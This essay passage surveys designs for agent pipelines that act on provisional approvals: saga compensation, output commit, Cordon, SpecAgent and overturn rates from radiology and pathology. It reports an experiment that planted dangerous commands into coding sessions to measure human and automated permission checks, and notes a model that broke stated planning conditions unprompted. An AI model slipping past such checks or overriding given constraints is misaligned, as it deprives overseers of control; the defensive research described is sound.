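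A crashed coordinator then no longer blocks the account. But other programs may already have used the new balance, and the participants may not compensate at the same time. A report produced between their compensations could show the order as canceled in the accounts system but live in the planning system, unless the protocol limits what each transaction may read.

The first reviewer's approval is like the early yes vote, and the compliance department's verdict is like the coordinator's decision. The method also has the same limit in both cases. A participant that has to hand out banknotes must still wait for the decision, because it can't compensate by itself if the decision goes the other way.

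### Who chooses the compensation

In the original design, a programmer wrote each compensating transaction Ci, which undoes the effects of a step Ti. Garcia-Molina and Salem thought writing Ci was often about as hard as writing Ti, although they admitted that a missile launch can't be undone. If a letter had already been sent, they proposed sending a second one explaining the problem. Agents choose their steps as they go, so a programmer can't write out the sequence in advance.

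Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, leaves the choice with the developer. Its Workflows product runs multi-step programs and permanently records each step's progress. In *How we built saga rollbacks for Cloudflare Workflows*, Kavitha, Malden and Venceslau explain how a developer can now give each step a compensating function, which they call a rollback handler. In their example, a program debits an account at Bank A and credits an account at Bank B. If the credit fails, the debit's handler pays the money back into the account at Bank A.

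When a workflow is about to fail permanently, the system searches its record for steps with handlers and runs those handlers in the reverse of the order the steps started. It uses start order rather than finish order because parallel steps can finish in any order. After a crash, the system recovers the handlers by running the workflow's code again. It reads the saved results of completed steps instead of repeating them, so it doesn't make a second payment.

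This works when the developer knows which steps are possible. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) is aimed at groups of language-model agents whose steps depend on a plan. In its main example, agents plan a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, and the user approves an itinerary. The system then turns the itinerary into a saga of five bookings, each with a cancellation as its compensation. It logs the inputs, outputs and reasoning behind every step, along with a graph of the dependencies between steps, and uses this log to determine what a compensation has to reverse.

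Much of this depends on the model's judgment. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in SagaLLM a language model writes the code that executes the plan, finds the compensating operation for each tool and works out that operation's inputs. Chang and Geng also slightly overstate what compensation can do when they write that a failed saga ends in a coherent return to the original state. In their own example, the airline may charge a fee for canceling the flight.

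RAC leaves less of the work to the model. It sits between an agent and its tools and records every tool call in a permanent log. To find a compensation, it checks the specifications from the agent's developer and the tool's description, and uses a language model to choose one only if neither provides it. A tool called "book flight", for example, can be labeled with "cancel flight" as its compensation. RAC finds the inputs the same way, so "cancel flight" receives the confirmation number that "book flight" returned. Ordinary code then runs the compensations in reverse order and gives the agent a summary, so the agent doesn't have to reason through the cleanup.

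### How the agent systems did in tests

Chang and Geng tested planning more than repair. In March 2025 they used four problems from REALM-Bench, a collection of planning and scheduling tasks, to compare SagaLLM with four language models working alone. In one problem, a family has to collect relatives and cook a turkey in time for dinner at 6:00. Then one relative's flight is delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7's new plan broke four of the stated conditions, for example by leaving the oven unattended and moving dinner to 6:30. GPT-o1's plan kept to the conditions until the model, unprompted, added half an hour to a drive in case of traffic.

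To fix this, SagaLLM stores each person's position and the conditions outside the model, and small separate agents check the new plan against them. This helps an agent replan after a rejection, but revising a dinner plan provides little evidence about whether a hotel will refund a booking.

The tests by Perera and colleagues come closer. They ran RAC on a simple agent that chooses one step at a time, and compared it with the same agent alone, the same agent with written recovery instructions, and SagaLLM. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran each problem three times.

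One set of problems came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in 97% of the airline problems, compared with 82% for the agent alone. These success rates can mislead because they include cases where the customer was handed over to a human with nothing left half done. In the telecom problems, SagaLLM had a 100% success rate but completed only 2% of the tasks itself. RAC completed 99%, but it took more time and used more tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

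The researchers also wrote three problems involving failures that the instructions didn't mention. The table shows the number of successes out of three, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with GPT-5.4, a stronger model.

| Problem | Agent alone | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory machines fail briefly and work on a second try | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
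| Machines fail permanently, so the agent must stop cleanly | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings always fails, so the agent must cancel the other two | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

The flight problem most resembles the supplier's case, because the agent has to undo steps that succeeded. RAC did best on it with the weaker model, but no system solved it with the stronger one. The paper lists 15 compensations by RAC on this problem, although three clean runs would need only six in total. With three runs per cell, any of these differences could be due to chance, but the results don't support the idea that a better model alone will make compensation reliable.

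Perera and colleagues report, as their main result, that RAC was 1.5 to 8 or more times better than SagaLLM in both time and tokens on complex problems. In one REALM-Bench task, SagaLLM used 250,000 tokens and took almost 11 minutes, while RAC used 10,000 and took 15 seconds. The agent alone did that task just as well with 11,000 tokens in 17 seconds, so the saving reflects SagaLLM's heavy planning more than RAC's repairs.

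SagaLLM could also get caught in a loop of planning and canceling. On the problem with permanently broken machines, when the researchers removed its limits, it went through ten rounds of replanning, used five million tokens and ran some 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. These wasted computing time in the simulation, but in a real purchasing department each one could be a message to a supplier.

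Three things weaken the comparison somewhat. The published SagaLLM code didn't run, so Perera and colleagues asked the SagaLLM team for help, got no reply, and repaired it themselves. Three of these four researchers work for WSO2, the software company that released RAC. Their paper also reports three successes out of three for RAC in one table and one out of three in another, on the same REALM-Bench task with the same model.

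### A rejection when nothing has failed

By 15:00 all of the purchasing agent's actions had succeeded, so most repair systems would not have started. Cloudflare's handlers run when a workflow fails, and RAC usually reacts to a tool error, so an email from the compliance department would not normally trigger either one.

The designer therefore has to make the rejection trigger the compensations. Garcia-Molina and Salem included a command for deliberately aborting a saga. In Cloudflare's system, a workflow's last step could wait for the final verdict and raise an error if the verdict is no. The workflow would then fail, and the handlers for the order, the schedule, the deposit and the specification would run. SagaLLM has what Chang and Geng call a rejection protocol, which runs compensations when a result fails validation. This is the closest of these mechanisms to a reviewer's verdict, but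 the validators are part of the system and check the work during the run, so somebody would still have to connect the compliance department to it.

A rejection also has to be handled differently from a technical fault. When a tool fails, RAC first retries if the fault looks temporary, then asks a model for another way to do the same thing, and compensates only if both attempts fail. Following these steps after a rejection would be harmful, because the agent might look for another way to pay a supplier the company had just turned down. RAC also lets users describe in a prompt what else should count as an error, and it goes straight to compensation for those errors, which suits a rejection better.

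The agent must also stop before the repair begins, or it may send the supplier another file at 15:01. When someone aborts a saga with parallel branches, Garcia-Molina and Salem's system ends all of the saga's running processes before it compensates for the committed steps. It logs the abort command before doing anything else, so that a crash partway through doesn't erase the rejection.

The company also has to decide how much to undo. RAC compensates for everything in the agent's log. If the agent bought from ten suppliers in one run, rejecting one supplier would also cancel the orders with the other nine. Giving each supplier a separate saga would prevent this if the purchases don't depend on each other. If they do, the company has to trace the dependent work, which is harder.

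### When the repair itself fails

Like any other action, a refund request can fail or its confirmation can get lost. Compensations therefore have to be idempotent, meaning that running one twice has the same effect as running it once.

"Subtract one from the number of reservations" fails this test because running it twice cancels two seats, while "Cancel reservation 4471" passes. Cloudflare's examples get the same result by giving each reversal its own unique key, like the payment keys described earlier. Helland and Campbell note that the number on a paper check has always served this purpose. A bank that sees the same check number twice on the same account doesn't pay twice.

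Unique keys don't help if the compensation is based on a wrong assumption about the original step. For example, a payment provider may charge a card and then fail before it returns a receipt. Cloudflare therefore also runs the failed step's compensation handler, and Kavitha and colleagues warn that this handler may have to work without the step's result.

Their own sample code shows how easy this is to get wrong. The handler for the debit at Bank A pays the money back even if Bank A refused the debit. The handler for the credit at Bank B does nothing if the result is missing, even though Bank B may have received the money. Both handlers would be safer if they first used the payment's key to check with the bank what had happened.

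Some compensations will keep failing however often the system retries them. Cloudflare's system then marks the rollback as failed and doesn't run the remaining handlers. RAC's published procedure also stops at the first failed compensation, and reports the error to the user. This would be a poor rule for the manufacturer because C4, the request to delete the specification, comes first. If it kept failing, the agent would never ask for the deposit back. Cloudflare's post includes an example of the code developers wrote by hand before the new feature, which handles this better by alerting an on-call engineer and moving on to the next repair.

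At that point somebody has to step in. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest preparing a second version of a compensation in case the first has a bug, or having a programmer fix the fault so that the saga can continue. They call manual repair inelegant but practical, since the saga blocks nobody in the meantime. Helland and Campbell instead recommend sending each broken promise to a human first, and writing software for the common cases only when that becomes too expensive.

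But a human can only deal with a problem that the log flags. If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, but they chose it because many harmless operations, such as printing a line of text, have no opposite, and an error each time would interrupt normal work. The rule would also cover an email tool that cannot unsend a message, so RAC could cancel the order, request the refund and skip the emailed specification without a warning. The log needs a separate entry for steps that nobody has undone, so that the manufacturer knows at 15:00 that a rejected supplier still has the confidential specification.

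## The case for working ahead while holding back outside effects

Between 09:00 and 15:00 the purchasing agent wrote an order and a schedule, which stayed in the manufacturer's own files, and sent the supplier a deposit and a specification. The middle position would have delayed only the deposit and the specification. Under it, the agent carries on as if the first verdict will stand, but works in a private copy of its workspace, and the pipeline releases nothing outsiders can see or act on until the verdict is final. If compliance rejects the supplier, the pipeline deletes the copy and cancels anything waiting to be sent.

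How much time this saves depends on the agent's work. An agent that mostly reads, calculates and drafts can finish nearly everything during the review, but one that mostly negotiates with suppliers soon runs out of work it can do without contacting them.

### Output commit

A computer system that saves its state can restart from the last saved copy after a crash, but it can't take back anything it sent to the outside world after saving that copy. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, gives the example of a printer, which can't undo printing a character. So before a system sends output, it must make sure it can recover the state that produced that output, whatever fails later. Engineers call this the output commit problem.

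Programs inside the system can exchange messages more freely because they can all roll back together. If a sender rolls back to a point before it sent a message, the receiver rolls back to a point before the message arrived. In the survey's definition, the outside world consists of the devices that cannot roll back. By that definition, a colleague who has read a draft schedule would be part of a company's outside world, even though she works in the same office.

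*Speculative Execution in a Distributed File System* (Nightingale, Chen and Flinn, 2005) uses the same idea to save time. A program that opens a file on a remote server normally waits while its computer checks with the server that the local copy is current. Speculator, the paper's extension to Linux, saves a checkpoint of the program and lets it continue as if the copy were current. If the check shows that the copy is out of date, Speculator restores the checkpoint.

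Speculator lets nothing that depends on a guess reach the user or an outside device until the server confirms the guess. Another program may read such results only if it becomes dependent on the guess too, so that both roll back together if the guess is wrong. Otherwise it has to wait. With Speculator, a standard network file system ran more than twice as fast on a local network, and more than 14 times as fast when each round trip took 30 milliseconds.

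Nightingale and colleagues list three conditions for working ahead to be worthwhile: the guesses are usually right, saving a checkpoint takes less time than waiting, and the computer has capacity to spare. An agent pipeline meets the second condition if copying a workspace takes seconds and the review takes hours. Whether it meets the first depends on how often final verdicts overturn provisional ones.

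*Distributed Speculative Execution for Resilient Cloud Applications* (Li, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to cloud services. The services pass results to one another before saving them permanently. A graph records which results depend on which, and the system holds back anything addressed to a user or an outside database until every result it depends on has been saved permanently. Philip Bernstein co-wrote both this paper and the textbook that advises databases against reading uncommitted values. The design is compatible with that advice because the uncommitted values can't leave the system.

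### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies output commit to agents. In its running example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an API key, which works like a password for programs. The agent summarizes the logs, writes a note on the repair and prepares a message for the on-call team. A reviewer who sees these steps one at a time may approve them all because each looks reasonable, but the message could reveal material from the key. Cordon therefore treats everything the agent does for one task as a single transaction and checks it as a whole before it releases any outside effects.

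Cordon intercepts each tool call before it runs. It applies file changes to a separate view of the workspace, the shadow state, where the agent can read its own changes but nobody else can see them. It holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox and records each one's destination, content, authorization and a unique key that prevents it from being sent twice. It also records what the agent derived each result from. A summary of a secret file still counts as derived from that file, even if it keeps none of the original words.

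The transaction can commit only under three conditions:

- It satisfies the user's current intent, the agent's current authority and the current policy.
- Every outside effect is still in the outbox.
- Cordon can still restore the files to their earlier state.

The first condition includes the rules that no secret may reach an unauthorized destination by any route and that a human approval covers only one action, one destination and one period of time. Because the condition refers to the current policy, the new version of a rule changed at 13:00 would apply to work from 09:20.

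If the transaction passes, Cordon moves the file changes into the real workspace and releases the approved effects. After a failure, refusal or timeout, it discards the shadow state, cancels the waiting effects and keeps a record of what happened. After a crash, Cordon doesn't repeat an effect that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Without that evidence, the case goes to a person or to compensation, as in a saga.

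Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows, each containing a harmful effect. An unprotected agent let all 45 effects through. Stand-ins for existing defenses, such as prompt guards, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, detected five after the damage and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. In one case, a cleanup command stayed within a folder where the agent had permission to work, so a sandbox would have allowed it. Cordon counted the staged deletions, found more than the policy allowed and discarded them.

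The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon was designed to catch. Every workflow also contained a risk, so the suite couldn't show how often Cordon stops harmless work. Two sets of ordinary tasks give some reassurance. The agent completed 90.0% of one set with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and it completed all of the other set either way.

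The rollback tests are more useful for comparing a private copy with later repair. In 15 trials, an agent made a mess of its files and then had to resume work after a rollback. Cordon discarded the changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent resumed correctly in all 15 trials. Git, the standard version-control tool for code, restored only the files it was tracking, which left a median of 73 differences, and the agent did not resume in any trial. A more thorough Git cleanup removed the leftover files, but three trials still failed because it did not restore the files' permissions. Cordon has less to reconstruct after a rollback because it does more bookkeeping in advance.

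The paper's main speed result is that Cordon reduced average task time by 24.6 to 27.9%, but this excludes time spent waiting for approval. With the wait included, tasks took 31.4 seconds when every request was approved, compared with 25.6 seconds for the unprotected agent, making Cordon 22.7% slower. When requests were refused, Cordon was 7.5% faster, mainly because refusal ended bad runs early.

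### Drafting up to the first change

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, hold effects back for a different reason, which is to let a small, cheap language model do most of the work while a large one checks it. Their system, SpecAgent, works in rounds.

1. The small model drafts up to six or eight steps. It carries out lookups at once, so that each new step builds on real information.
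2. When it reaches an action that would change something, such as refunding an order, it stops and holds that action.
3. The large model reads the whole draft in one pass and accepts the longest run of sound steps from the beginning.
4. If it accepts everything, the held action runs. Otherwise it discards the first bad step and all later ones, and supplies a replacement for the bad step.

The large model discards the later steps even if they look fine, because the small model chose them after seeing the result of a mistake. A draft that contains only lookups goes through without review.

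The table gives the percentage of tasks each arrangement completed, and SpecAgent's running time as a share of the large model's.

| Tasks | Small model alone | Large model alone | SpecAgent | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 80.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 41% |
| Retail customer service | 80.4 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 54% |
| Business workflows | 6.8 | 15.2 | 10.5 | 57% |
| Food delivery | 34.0 | 48.0 | 44.5 | 69% |

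SpecAgent nearly matched the large model where the small one was already competent. On the business workflows, which most resemble the purchasing agent's work, it closed less than half of the gap between the two models. Such review catches a bad step but can't turn a poor draft into a good one. SpecAgent also needed 30 to 87% more computation, because the large model had to read so much. In another test, with the small model on a single local graphics card and the large ones in the cloud, SpecAgent saved money but little or no time.

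The large model's standard for accepting a step also mattered. In the retail tasks, success fell from 87.7% to 82.5% when the model accepted only the exact step it would have taken itself. A human reviewer who sends back every order they would have worded differently is likely to waste good work in the same way.

Wang and colleagues also ran the published code of an earlier system that guesses the customer's next message and acts on the guess in the background. The code made these changes in the live environment and never checked them against the real message. It completed 72.0% of the airline tasks and 48.5% of the retail tasks, fewer than the small model completed alone. Wang and colleagues did not establish the cause, but the unchecked live changes are a plausible part of it.

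Cordon lets an agent work much further ahead than SpecAgent does. SpecAgent's draft ends at the first change, since later steps would depend on the outcome. If a draft order counts as a change to the company's records, the purchasing agent would stop at 09:20 and wait until 15:00. In Cordon's shadow state, it could write the order, read it back and draw up the schedule from it. Stopping at the first change wastes little time when the reviewer takes seconds, but for a six-hour review the agent needs something closer to Cordon.

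### From seconds to hours

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts a coding agent's next tool calls and runs them early, each in a private overlay that stores only its changes to the shared files. Results enter the real workspace in the agent's order, and only if the agent makes the predicted call and the files the call read have not changed. Network messages can't leave an overlay. On three sets of coding tasks, agents progressed about 1.3 times as fast, and an audit of 4,010 checks found no result that the system had wrongly accepted.

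The typical tool call in those tests took between 2 and 12 seconds. Speculator waits for a file server, SpecAgent waits for a language model, and the approvals in Cordon's tests added roughly 12 seconds to a task. Using any of these designs for a compliance verdict that takes six hours goes beyond what the researchers built and tested. For instance, TomasuLLM's check compares file versions, which cannot show whether a supplier is honest.

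The longer wait also lets more work accumulate on a single unconfirmed approval and gives other people more time to change the records it relies on. Cordon discards everything after a timeout, so a pipeline for human reviewers would need a time limit longer than its slowest review.

### Suspending only what depends on the verdict

*Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) describes the simplest kind of pause, in which the workflow stops at a review point, shows the reviewer a draft with the evidence, and resumes from a checkpoint when the reviewer answers. Jarmak warned that this kind of pause can hold up unrelated work.

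*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which only the doubtful call waits. The system saves the call with all its inputs, asks the approver, and tells the agent that the call is pending and how long the answer may take. The agent can work on other tasks and receives a notice when the answer arrives. The pending status matters because an agent that got an ordinary success message might tell the accounts department that it had paid the deposit.

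Selective continuation goes a step further and sorts the remaining work by what it needs:

- Steps that need the real result of a held action, such as the bank's receipt for the deposit, stop.
- Steps that rely on the provisional approval but need nothing from outside, such as the delivery schedule, continue in the private copy.
- Steps that depend on neither, such as orders from other suppliers, go ahead as usual.

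Working ahead while holding back outside effects requires a reliable record of dependencies and a hold that survives a restart. Zhang and colleagues stopped their system at various points and let new processes take over. If a result was still staged when the system stopped, the original records stayed unchanged and all later work stopped. In 1,080 checks, the new processes never released later work without a valid result.

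A held action needs the same second check shortly before dispatch as any other approved action. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a controller that builds this check into the release. When a person approves an action, the controller adds the approval to the information it already has and evaluates the action again under its usual rules, so approval alone doesn't authorize it. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* resumes a call with exactly the inputs it saved, so the agent can't raise the amount of a payment after the approval. A pipeline can use both safeguards.

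### Release unless somebody objects

A pipeline can also release a held effect when a set time passes without an objection. Optimistic rollups, which make blockchains cheaper to use, work this way on a large scale.

A blockchain such as Ethereum is a ledger that many computers check independently, which makes every entry expensive. An optimistic rollup processes transactions on a separate system and posts the results to the main chain, along with the data needed to recompute them. The main chain initially accepts the results without checking them, but anyone who finds an error can dispute them during a challenge period, commonly about seven days. In many designs, the two sides narrow their disagreement to one small step of the calculation, and the main chain runs that step to settle the dispute. If nobody has successfully challenged the results by the deadline, they become final.

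People who trade within the rollup don't wait for this, so someone who receives tokens on Monday morning can spend them that afternoon. The delay applies to withdrawals to the main chain, because the main chain can't retrieve tokens it has released if the rollup's results turn out to be false. Users in a hurry can often get their tokens from a trader who checks the data, pays out at once for a fee and collects the withdrawal a week later.

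A company can copy a rollup's challenge period more easily than the conditions that make it safe. Anyone with the right software can recompute a rollup's results and get the same answer, and people with money in the rollup have a reason to do so. Few people can read a supplier's file, they may all be away, and two of them may disagree about the same accounts, so a lack of objections is weak evidence that the approval was sound. A challenge period suits steps that many colleagues have the ability and a reason to check, such as a change to a shared price list. For a new supplier, the manufacturer should insist on an explicit verdict.

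### The supplier's day with an outbox

Under the middle position, the purchasing agent keeps to its original timetable. It writes the order at 09:20 and the schedule at 10:00, both in the private copy. It prepares the deposit at 11:30 and the specification at 13:30, and the pipeline puts both in the outbox.

The sales agent that promised a customer delivery in March would no longer find the schedule at 11:00. It could wait until 15:00, or, under Speculator's second rule, it could read the schedule and become dependent on the same approval. If it did the latter, its promise to the customer would go into the outbox too.

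If compliance approves the supplier at 15:00, the pipeline checks the deposit against the current facts and rules, pays it, confirms that the payment went through and then sends the specification. The table compares this with the other positions, assuming that the agent always needs the same time for each step.

| Position | Deposit paid | Specification sent | Cleanup if compliance rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
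| Wait | 17:30 | 19:30 | None |
| Act and repair | 11:30 | 13:30 | Withdraw the order and schedule, request a refund, ask the supplier to delete the file |
| Work ahead | 15:00 | Just after 15:00 | Delete the private copy and empty the outbox |

Working ahead saves two and a half hours on the deposit and about four and a half on the specification compared with waiting. A rejection wastes only the agent's computing time. But the deposit was supposed to reserve production capacity at 11:30, and the supplier may have given that capacity to another customer by 15:00.

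### Where a private copy is not enough

Working ahead stops being useful when the next step needs a real answer from outside. If the supplier has to choose between two designs before the agent can finish the specification, a question held in the outbox gets no reply. The agent could guess the reply and continue, but a chain of guesses quickly becomes unreliable. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that exact predictions of coding agents' actions were right 20.9% of the time for one step, but only 2.4% for a chain of three and 1.2% for a chain of five. A guess between two designs would be right more often, but a plan that rests on five such guesses would still usually be wrong somewhere.

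Holding back replies in a conversation causes the same difficulty. When Wang and colleagues made SpecAgent hold its replies to customers in the retail tasks, the large model had to work more than three times as often, tasks took at least two and a half times as long, and fewer succeeded. They let replies go out immediately in both customer-service domains and the food-delivery tasks, reasoning that a reply changes no database. But a message can disclose a confidential specification without changing a database. Designers who exempt messages from holding therefore need to specify which ones, and might allow a question about delivery dates but not a promise or an attachment.

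Lookups can also leave traces. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an outside service may keep a lookup in its access log even after SpecAgent discards it. If the purchasing agent searches the supplier's online catalog for 40 part numbers, the supplier may learn what the manufacturer plans to build. TomasuLLM avoids this by keeping network messages out of early work, but a purchasing agent with no network access can't compare prices. The company could instead list the outside sources an agent may consult during a review.

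Finally, held work can conflict with changes that other people make in the meantime. Suppose that at 12:30 a planner raises the forecast from 1,000 parts to 1,400, while the order in the private copy still says 1,000. AOSPEC, a system for running tool calls early, reuses held work only if the whole shared file system is unchanged since the copy was made. That is safe and simple, but in a busy company some file will change within six hours, so the agent would lose nearly all its work. TomasuLLM checks only the files that each call read, so it would invalidate the order but not a price comparison that never used the forecast. But it needs a complete record of what the agent read, and an agent that picked up the figure of 1,000 from a conversation may have left no record of it.

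Two private copies can conflict even when each is correct by itself. If $20,000 remains in the budget and two agents each prepare a $20,000 order, both orders look affordable until the pipeline tries to release them. The company can prevent this by reserving the money in the shared budget as soon as the first agent drafts its order. But the reservation is not private. Other agents will see it and plan around it, and somebody has to cancel it if compliance rejects the order.

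## How often, and how late, first verdicts are overturned

The one-in-twenty rejection rate used earlier for new suppliers was an assumption. Waiting six hours would rarely prevent any harm if compliance reversed only one approval in five hundred, but if it reversed one in three, the first verdict would hardly be worth acting on.

Real figures for agent pipelines are scarce because few companies record two verdicts on the same step. Hospitals have kept comparable records for decades. In two of their routines, a doctor treats a patient based on a quick reading, and a slower, better reading follows.

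### Overnight radiology reports

In many teaching hospitals, a radiology resident, a doctor still training in the specialty, reads the scans taken at night. The emergency physician uses this preliminary report to treat patients or send them home, and a senior radiologist issues the final report later. For abdominal scans, this usually happens the next morning, according to *Interpretation discrepancies of abdominal imaging by on-call radiology residents*. *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees* gives a delay of minutes to days. In one of its scenarios, a resident reads a head scan as normal, and the physician diagnoses a benign headache and discharges the patient. Up to 36 hours later, the senior radiologist issues a final report of bleeding inside the skull, and the hospital has to call the patient back.

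The overturn rate depends heavily on what counts as a reversal. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* covers 993 CT and MRI examinations from 21 night shifts.

| Disagreement found by the senior radiologist | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 144 | 14.5% |
| Serious enough to alter the patient's care | 56 | 5.6% |
| Major | 18 | 1.8% |

Most of the 144 were minor, comparable to a compliance officer correcting a phone number in a supplier's file. The 5.6% figure is closer to an overturn rate in the sense used here, and it still amounts to two or three patients a night.

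Other studies show an even wider gap between disagreement and changed treatment. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology*, a systematic review, includes a study of abdominal CT in which the second reader disagreed with 17% of reports but changed treatment in 3%. Three studies of CT scans after injuries found disagreement in 26 to 37% of cases, but in one, the second reading changed care for only 2.3% of patients. In a study of chest CT, by contrast, 9% of cases had clinically important changes. The review did not have enough data to combine the studies into one estimate.

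A pipeline that logged every correction as an overturned verdict could therefore make waiting look several times more useful than it is. But a scan doesn't change between its two readings, so these rates reflect errors and differences of opinion. An agent pipeline also has to count approvals that become outdated.

### Frozen sections

During an operation, a surgeon may need to know whether a lump is cancerous, or whether a tumor reaches the edge of the tissue already removed. In a procedure called a frozen section, a pathologist freezes a sample, slices it and examines it under a microscope, typically within about 20 minutes, while the patient is still under anesthetic. Permanent sections, made later from tissue preserved in formalin and embedded in wax, show the cells more clearly. The permanent verdict usually takes a day or more, so it comes after the operation.

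*Discrepancies with Final Diagnosis in Head and Neck Intraoperative Frozen Section* cites earlier studies in which 1 to 4% of frozen sections had major errors. A much larger comparison, *Telepathology consultation for frozen section diagnosis in China*, found fewer disagreements. Senior pathologists read 4,726 cases remotely, and the permanent sections contradicted 11 of their diagnoses (0.23%). Among 4,741 cases from one hospital, 0.65% disagreed, and nearly all of those errors were false negatives, in which the frozen section missed a disease. That rate excludes another 604 of the hospital's cases that had no matching permanent diagnosis.

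Averages like these can hide some kinds of verdict that are much less reliable. In *The Evaluation of Intra-Operative Frozen Section Diagnosis Accuracy of Ovarian Tumors*, permanent sections confirmed 97 of 100 tumors that the frozen section had classed as benign. But of the 15 classed as borderline, seven turned out to be more aggressive. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly three quarters. The surgeon could still tell from the word "borderline" that the verdict might change. The manufacturer could likewise keep one overturn rate for suppliers that its first reviewer approved with reservations and another for those approved without.

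Wrong verdicts can lead to too much surgery or too little. *Utility of intraoperative pathology consultations of whipple resection specimens* compares 95 matched pairs of frozen and permanent sections from a major operation on the pancreas. Three pairs disagreed, and in two of those the frozen section had missed a cancer at the edge. *Intraoperative Assessment of Anatomical Resection Margin Using a Novel Asymmetric Linear Stapler* reports a small series of lung operations in which frozen sections suggested tumor at 12 edges and permanent sections confirmed only four. The surgeons had already removed extra tissue at the other eight, but they had stayed within the type of operation they had planned, so these false alarms did the patients relatively little harm.

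Pathologists can also defer, giving no firm diagnosis until the permanent sections are ready, if the frozen section is unclear and the surgeon's next act can't be undone. The surgeon then usually does the smaller operation and operates again if necessary. Suppose a young patient has an ovarian tumor that the pathologist can't classify. Removing both ovaries and the womb would end her chance of becoming pregnant, so the surgeon may remove only the affected ovary and wait for the final diagnosis.

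The purchasing agent's first reviewer could defer in the same way at 09:00, by approving the draft order and leaving the deposit and the specification to compliance. A reviewer who defers every hard case has a lower overturn rate than an equally skilled colleague who always answers, because the reviewer gives no first verdict on those cases. A company comparing reviewers should look at how often they defer as well as how often they are reversed.

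### One dangerous command in a long session

A coding agent may ask its user for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people review such requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

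The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the check's rate stayed flat.

These results also show that an overturn rate can be misleading. Every planted command should have been blocked, but the testers approved 910 of them. If the automated check had reviewed those approvals, it would have overturned 800, or 88%. If the testers had instead reviewed the check's 116 approvals, they would have overturned six, or 5%. A manager who saw only the 5% might conclude that the check was reliable, although all 116 approvals were wrong.

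A simple formula separates the two reviewers' contributions. Let e be the share of first approvals that are wrong, s the share of those that the second reviewer catches, and f the share of sound approvals that the second reviewer reverses by mistake. Then:

overturn rate = e × s + (1 − e) × f

Suppose 5% of approvals are wrong and the second reviewer never reverses a sound one. A second reviewer who catches errors at the automated check's rate would overturn about 4.5% of all approvals, and one who catches them at the testers' rate would overturn about 0.7%, even though the first reviewer is equally good in both cases. A company can estimate s, the share of wrong approvals the second reviewer catches, as the vendor did, by planting steps it knows are bad.

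The 13.6% may not hold in a working company, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake. Anthropic was also testing its own product, in an article announcing that the product would become the default. The published results cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how often the check would stop harmless ones. In a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests wear people down, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

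Anthropic also had a model regrade real sessions that its safety system had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. This supports the experiment only loosely, because users chose their own setting and may have used the two settings for different work.

However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with only 3% of single permission requests. Part of the gap must come from the requests themselves, since most are probably routine. A user may also reject a safe plan because they wanted something else. But a plan also gives users a real decision to make. The purchasing agent's reviewer would probably think more carefully about one proposal covering the order, the deposit and the specification than about each item as it came up.

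### What hindsight adds

A late reviewer often knows how things turned out. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how much this knowledge helps a language model reviewer. They simulated an online retailer's back office, where small models acting as agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. A fixed program judged success by comparing the final records with the correct ones. They collected 62 runs that reliably failed, averaging 66 steps each, and 25 that reliably succeeded.

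They then gave other models one of two jobs:

- In the review after the fact, the model read a whole failed run, knew that it had failed, and chose one step and one replacement action.
- In the live review, the model saw the run only up to the present. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, it could let the action go ahead or replace it. It could step in once per run and didn't know how the run would end.

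To score a correction, the system restored the state from before the chosen step, replaced the agent's action with the correction and let the original agent continue. It did this five times with the correction and five times with the agent's original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates. If the agent succeeds four times out of five with the correction and once without it, the score is +60 percentage points. Without this comparison, reviewers would get credit for lucky reruns. When the researchers restarted failed runs from random steps without correcting anything, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time.

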